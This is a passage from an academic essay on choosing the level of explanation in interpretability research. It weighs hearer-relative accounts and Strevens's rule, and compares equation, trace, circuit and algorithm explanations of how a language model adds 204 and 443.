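If explanatory virtues such as simplicity are signs of truth, they can help us choose between two explanations when we suspect that one is false, but not when we already have good evidence that a coarse explanation and a fine one are both true. We could still value simplicity for its own sake or because it helps us understand, but we would need to defend that preference separately.

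An explanation's fruitfulness is how probable it made data that researchers had not yet seen. This virtue comes closest to answering a practical question about levels, and Geiger, Harding and Icard appeal to it when they require an algorithm to predict a network's behaviour on new inputs. Researchers still have to decide which new inputs matter, because an explanation of how a model adds could predict its behaviour on longer numbers but not on numbers written in words.

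### What the hearer already believes

How long an explanation needs to be depends on what its audience already knows. "The model carried the 1" is enough for someone who learned column addition at school, but anyone else would need a longer explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow for this by measuring conciseness relative to a background theory, while other researchers include the hearer in their definition of a good explanation.

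In *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) start from counterfactual explanations, which identify changes that would have led to a different outcome. They argue that a good explanation must also take into account how strongly the hearer already believes each fact we could offer. They use this to show why language models' outputs are hard to explain well.

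*Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026) describes a formal scheme of a similar kind. The hearer, A, has a model of how the system behaves, M_A, and some beliefs about the situation, B_A. These are not enough to account for an event T. An explanation X is whatever we have to add to the hearer's beliefs so that T follows:

M_A, B_A + X ⊨ T

Suppose two people wonder why a model answered 647. One knows that the model always repeats the last total in its trace but hasn't seen the trace, so we only need to say that the last total was 647. The other knows that the model adds correctly but thinks the question was 204 + 453, so we should say that the second number was 443. In the scheme, this second explanation is counterfactual because it replaces a belief the hearer already had. Both explanations can be true, but swapping them would help neither person.

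The formula is not enough, because it requires only that the hearer can derive the outcome. Salmon's example of the man on birth control pills meets this condition, although the pills don't explain why he doesn't get pregnant. The hearer's beliefs about the system might also be false. Someone who believes that Claude adds in columns could derive 95 from the digits of 36 and 59, and would become more confident in that mistaken belief.

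*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) considers the hearer together with the causal facts. It combines the interventionist idea of what-if questions with a theory of how people communicate in conversation. Widely recognised explanatory virtues follow from this account, without separate rules for each. If the account is right, an explanation is good partly because it is helpful to tell someone, and we shouldn't expect to identify good explanations through experiments on the model alone.

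An account like this can select a level for a particular person with a particular question, but not one level for everybody. An engineer who has read the trace a hundred times and a customer who has never seen it may need explanations at different levels, though both explanations should be true.

### Removing detail until the cause stops being one kind

In 2008, Michael Strevens, a philosopher of science, proposed a rule for choosing the level of an explanation that doesn't depend on the hearer. We start with a detailed description of the causes, from which the outcome follows, and remove details or make them less exact as long as the outcome still follows. We stop just before the description would cover causes of different kinds. Franklin-Hall cites Strevens's theory as a rival to interventionism on which some high-level explanations can be objectively better than low-level ones.

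Under the rule, we can replace the exact speed of Suzy's rock with "faster than 3 metres per second", but not with "a fast rock or a bomb", because rocks and bombs break windows by different processes. Likewise, we can replace a head's exact activations with the digit they encode if the answer stays the same, but we can't merge the trace and the question into one cause.

The rule deals well with the odd combinations that cause trouble for proportionality. But to apply it to a network, we need to know when two processes are of the same kind. Strevens judged this by how similar the physical processes are. Taken literally, that standard might count two runs of the same model on different kinds of chip as different kinds of process, although no explanation of the model's arithmetic depends on the chip. If we judge by the steps of the computation instead, runs on different chips count as the same,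 and column addition differs from Claude's method. If we judge only by the result, column addition and Claude's method also count as the same.

How far we can simplify also depends on which outcome we are explaining. We can remove a detail only if the outcome still follows without it, and a detail that doesn't affect the model's answer may still be needed to explain its confidence in that answer. So we can use Strevens's rule to decide how far to simplify once we have chosen an outcome and a standard of similarity.

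### Three questions about one model

Siegel and Craver would begin by asking what we want to explain. The answer strongly affects which explanation of a model's arithmetic does best. The table compares four explanations on three questions. The algorithm explanation consists of a method, such as combining a rough total with a last digit, and evidence of where the method's variables are in the network.

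| Explanation | Why 647 rather than 657? | Why does the right answer survive a corrupted step? | Will the model add correctly in a new format? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation, Y = X₁ + X₂ | The second number was 443, not 453 | No account of the edit | Yes, in any format |
| Trace | The last totals were 644 and 647 | Wrongly predicts a changed answer | Unclear, even if the model writes the same steps |
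| Circuit | Certain heads carried a 4, not a 5 | The model attended less to the edited number | Unclear if researchers found it in one format |
| Algorithm | The rough total and last digit fit 647 | Only a partial account, unless it includes the trace | Yes, if the same variables appear |

To explain why the model answered 647 rather than 657, we need to find something that, if changed, would have changed only the tens digit. The second number in the question qualifies, and so do the written totals, since Kang and colleagues found that changing the last two totals together nearly always changed the answer. The best short explanation is that the question contained 443, the model wrote 644 and then 647, and it gave the last total as its answer. A circuit could show which heads copied the digits, but if any heads carrying the same digits would have led to the same answer, naming them doesn't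 help explain why the tens digit was 4 rather than 5.

This verdict is provisional because the edits don't show what happened in an ordinary run. If the model sometimes wrote a wrong total in both places by accident, left it uncorrected and still gave the right answer, the trace would be a poor explanation. We should then instead cite the numbers in the question and the circuit that adds them.

The trace does much worse on the second question. If a researcher changes 644 to 654 in one place, following the written steps would give 657, but the model usually still answers 647. The equation gives the right answer but doesn't explain why the edit failed. The rule about the two copies of each total does better because it predicts which edits will fail. The shift in the model's attention helps explain why the rule holds.

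In most cases, the model openly corrected the error in its trace, and that correction may well have led to the right answer. A researcher could test this by deleting each correction and making the model continue from the error. If its answers then became wrong, the written correction would be a better explanation of the original right answers than the shift in attention is. The researcher would still need to look inside the model to learn what prompted the correction. Eftekharizadeh warns that behavioural and internal tests of the explanations models give after answering can disagree, and the same caution seems sensible for corrections.

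The third question is partly about prediction. Suppose we want to know whether the model can add numbers with spaces between the digits, as in 2 0 4 + 4 4 3. We could test this format, but we can't test every possible format, and we couldn't learn from a score why the model had failed. The equation always predicts success, so we can't use it to predict when the model will fail. The trace is an unreliable guide because the model's dependence on it changed greatly when Kang and colleagues used other instructions.

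The algorithm is the best explanation if researchers can check whether its variables take the right values in the new format. Huang and colleagues successfully predicted when a model's answers would be correct after a change of currency, which is some evidence that this can work, though they studied other tasks. If a record of the model's scores in similar formats predicted its success just as well, we would not need the algorithm for prediction alone.

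A failure could also make the circuit the better explanation. With spaces, the model may receive 443 as three tokens instead of one. If the heads that collect the second number then picked up only the final 3, the rest of the algorithm might work correctly but add 204 and 3, giving 207. To explain that answer, we would have to describe how those heads read the tokens, which made no difference in the original format.
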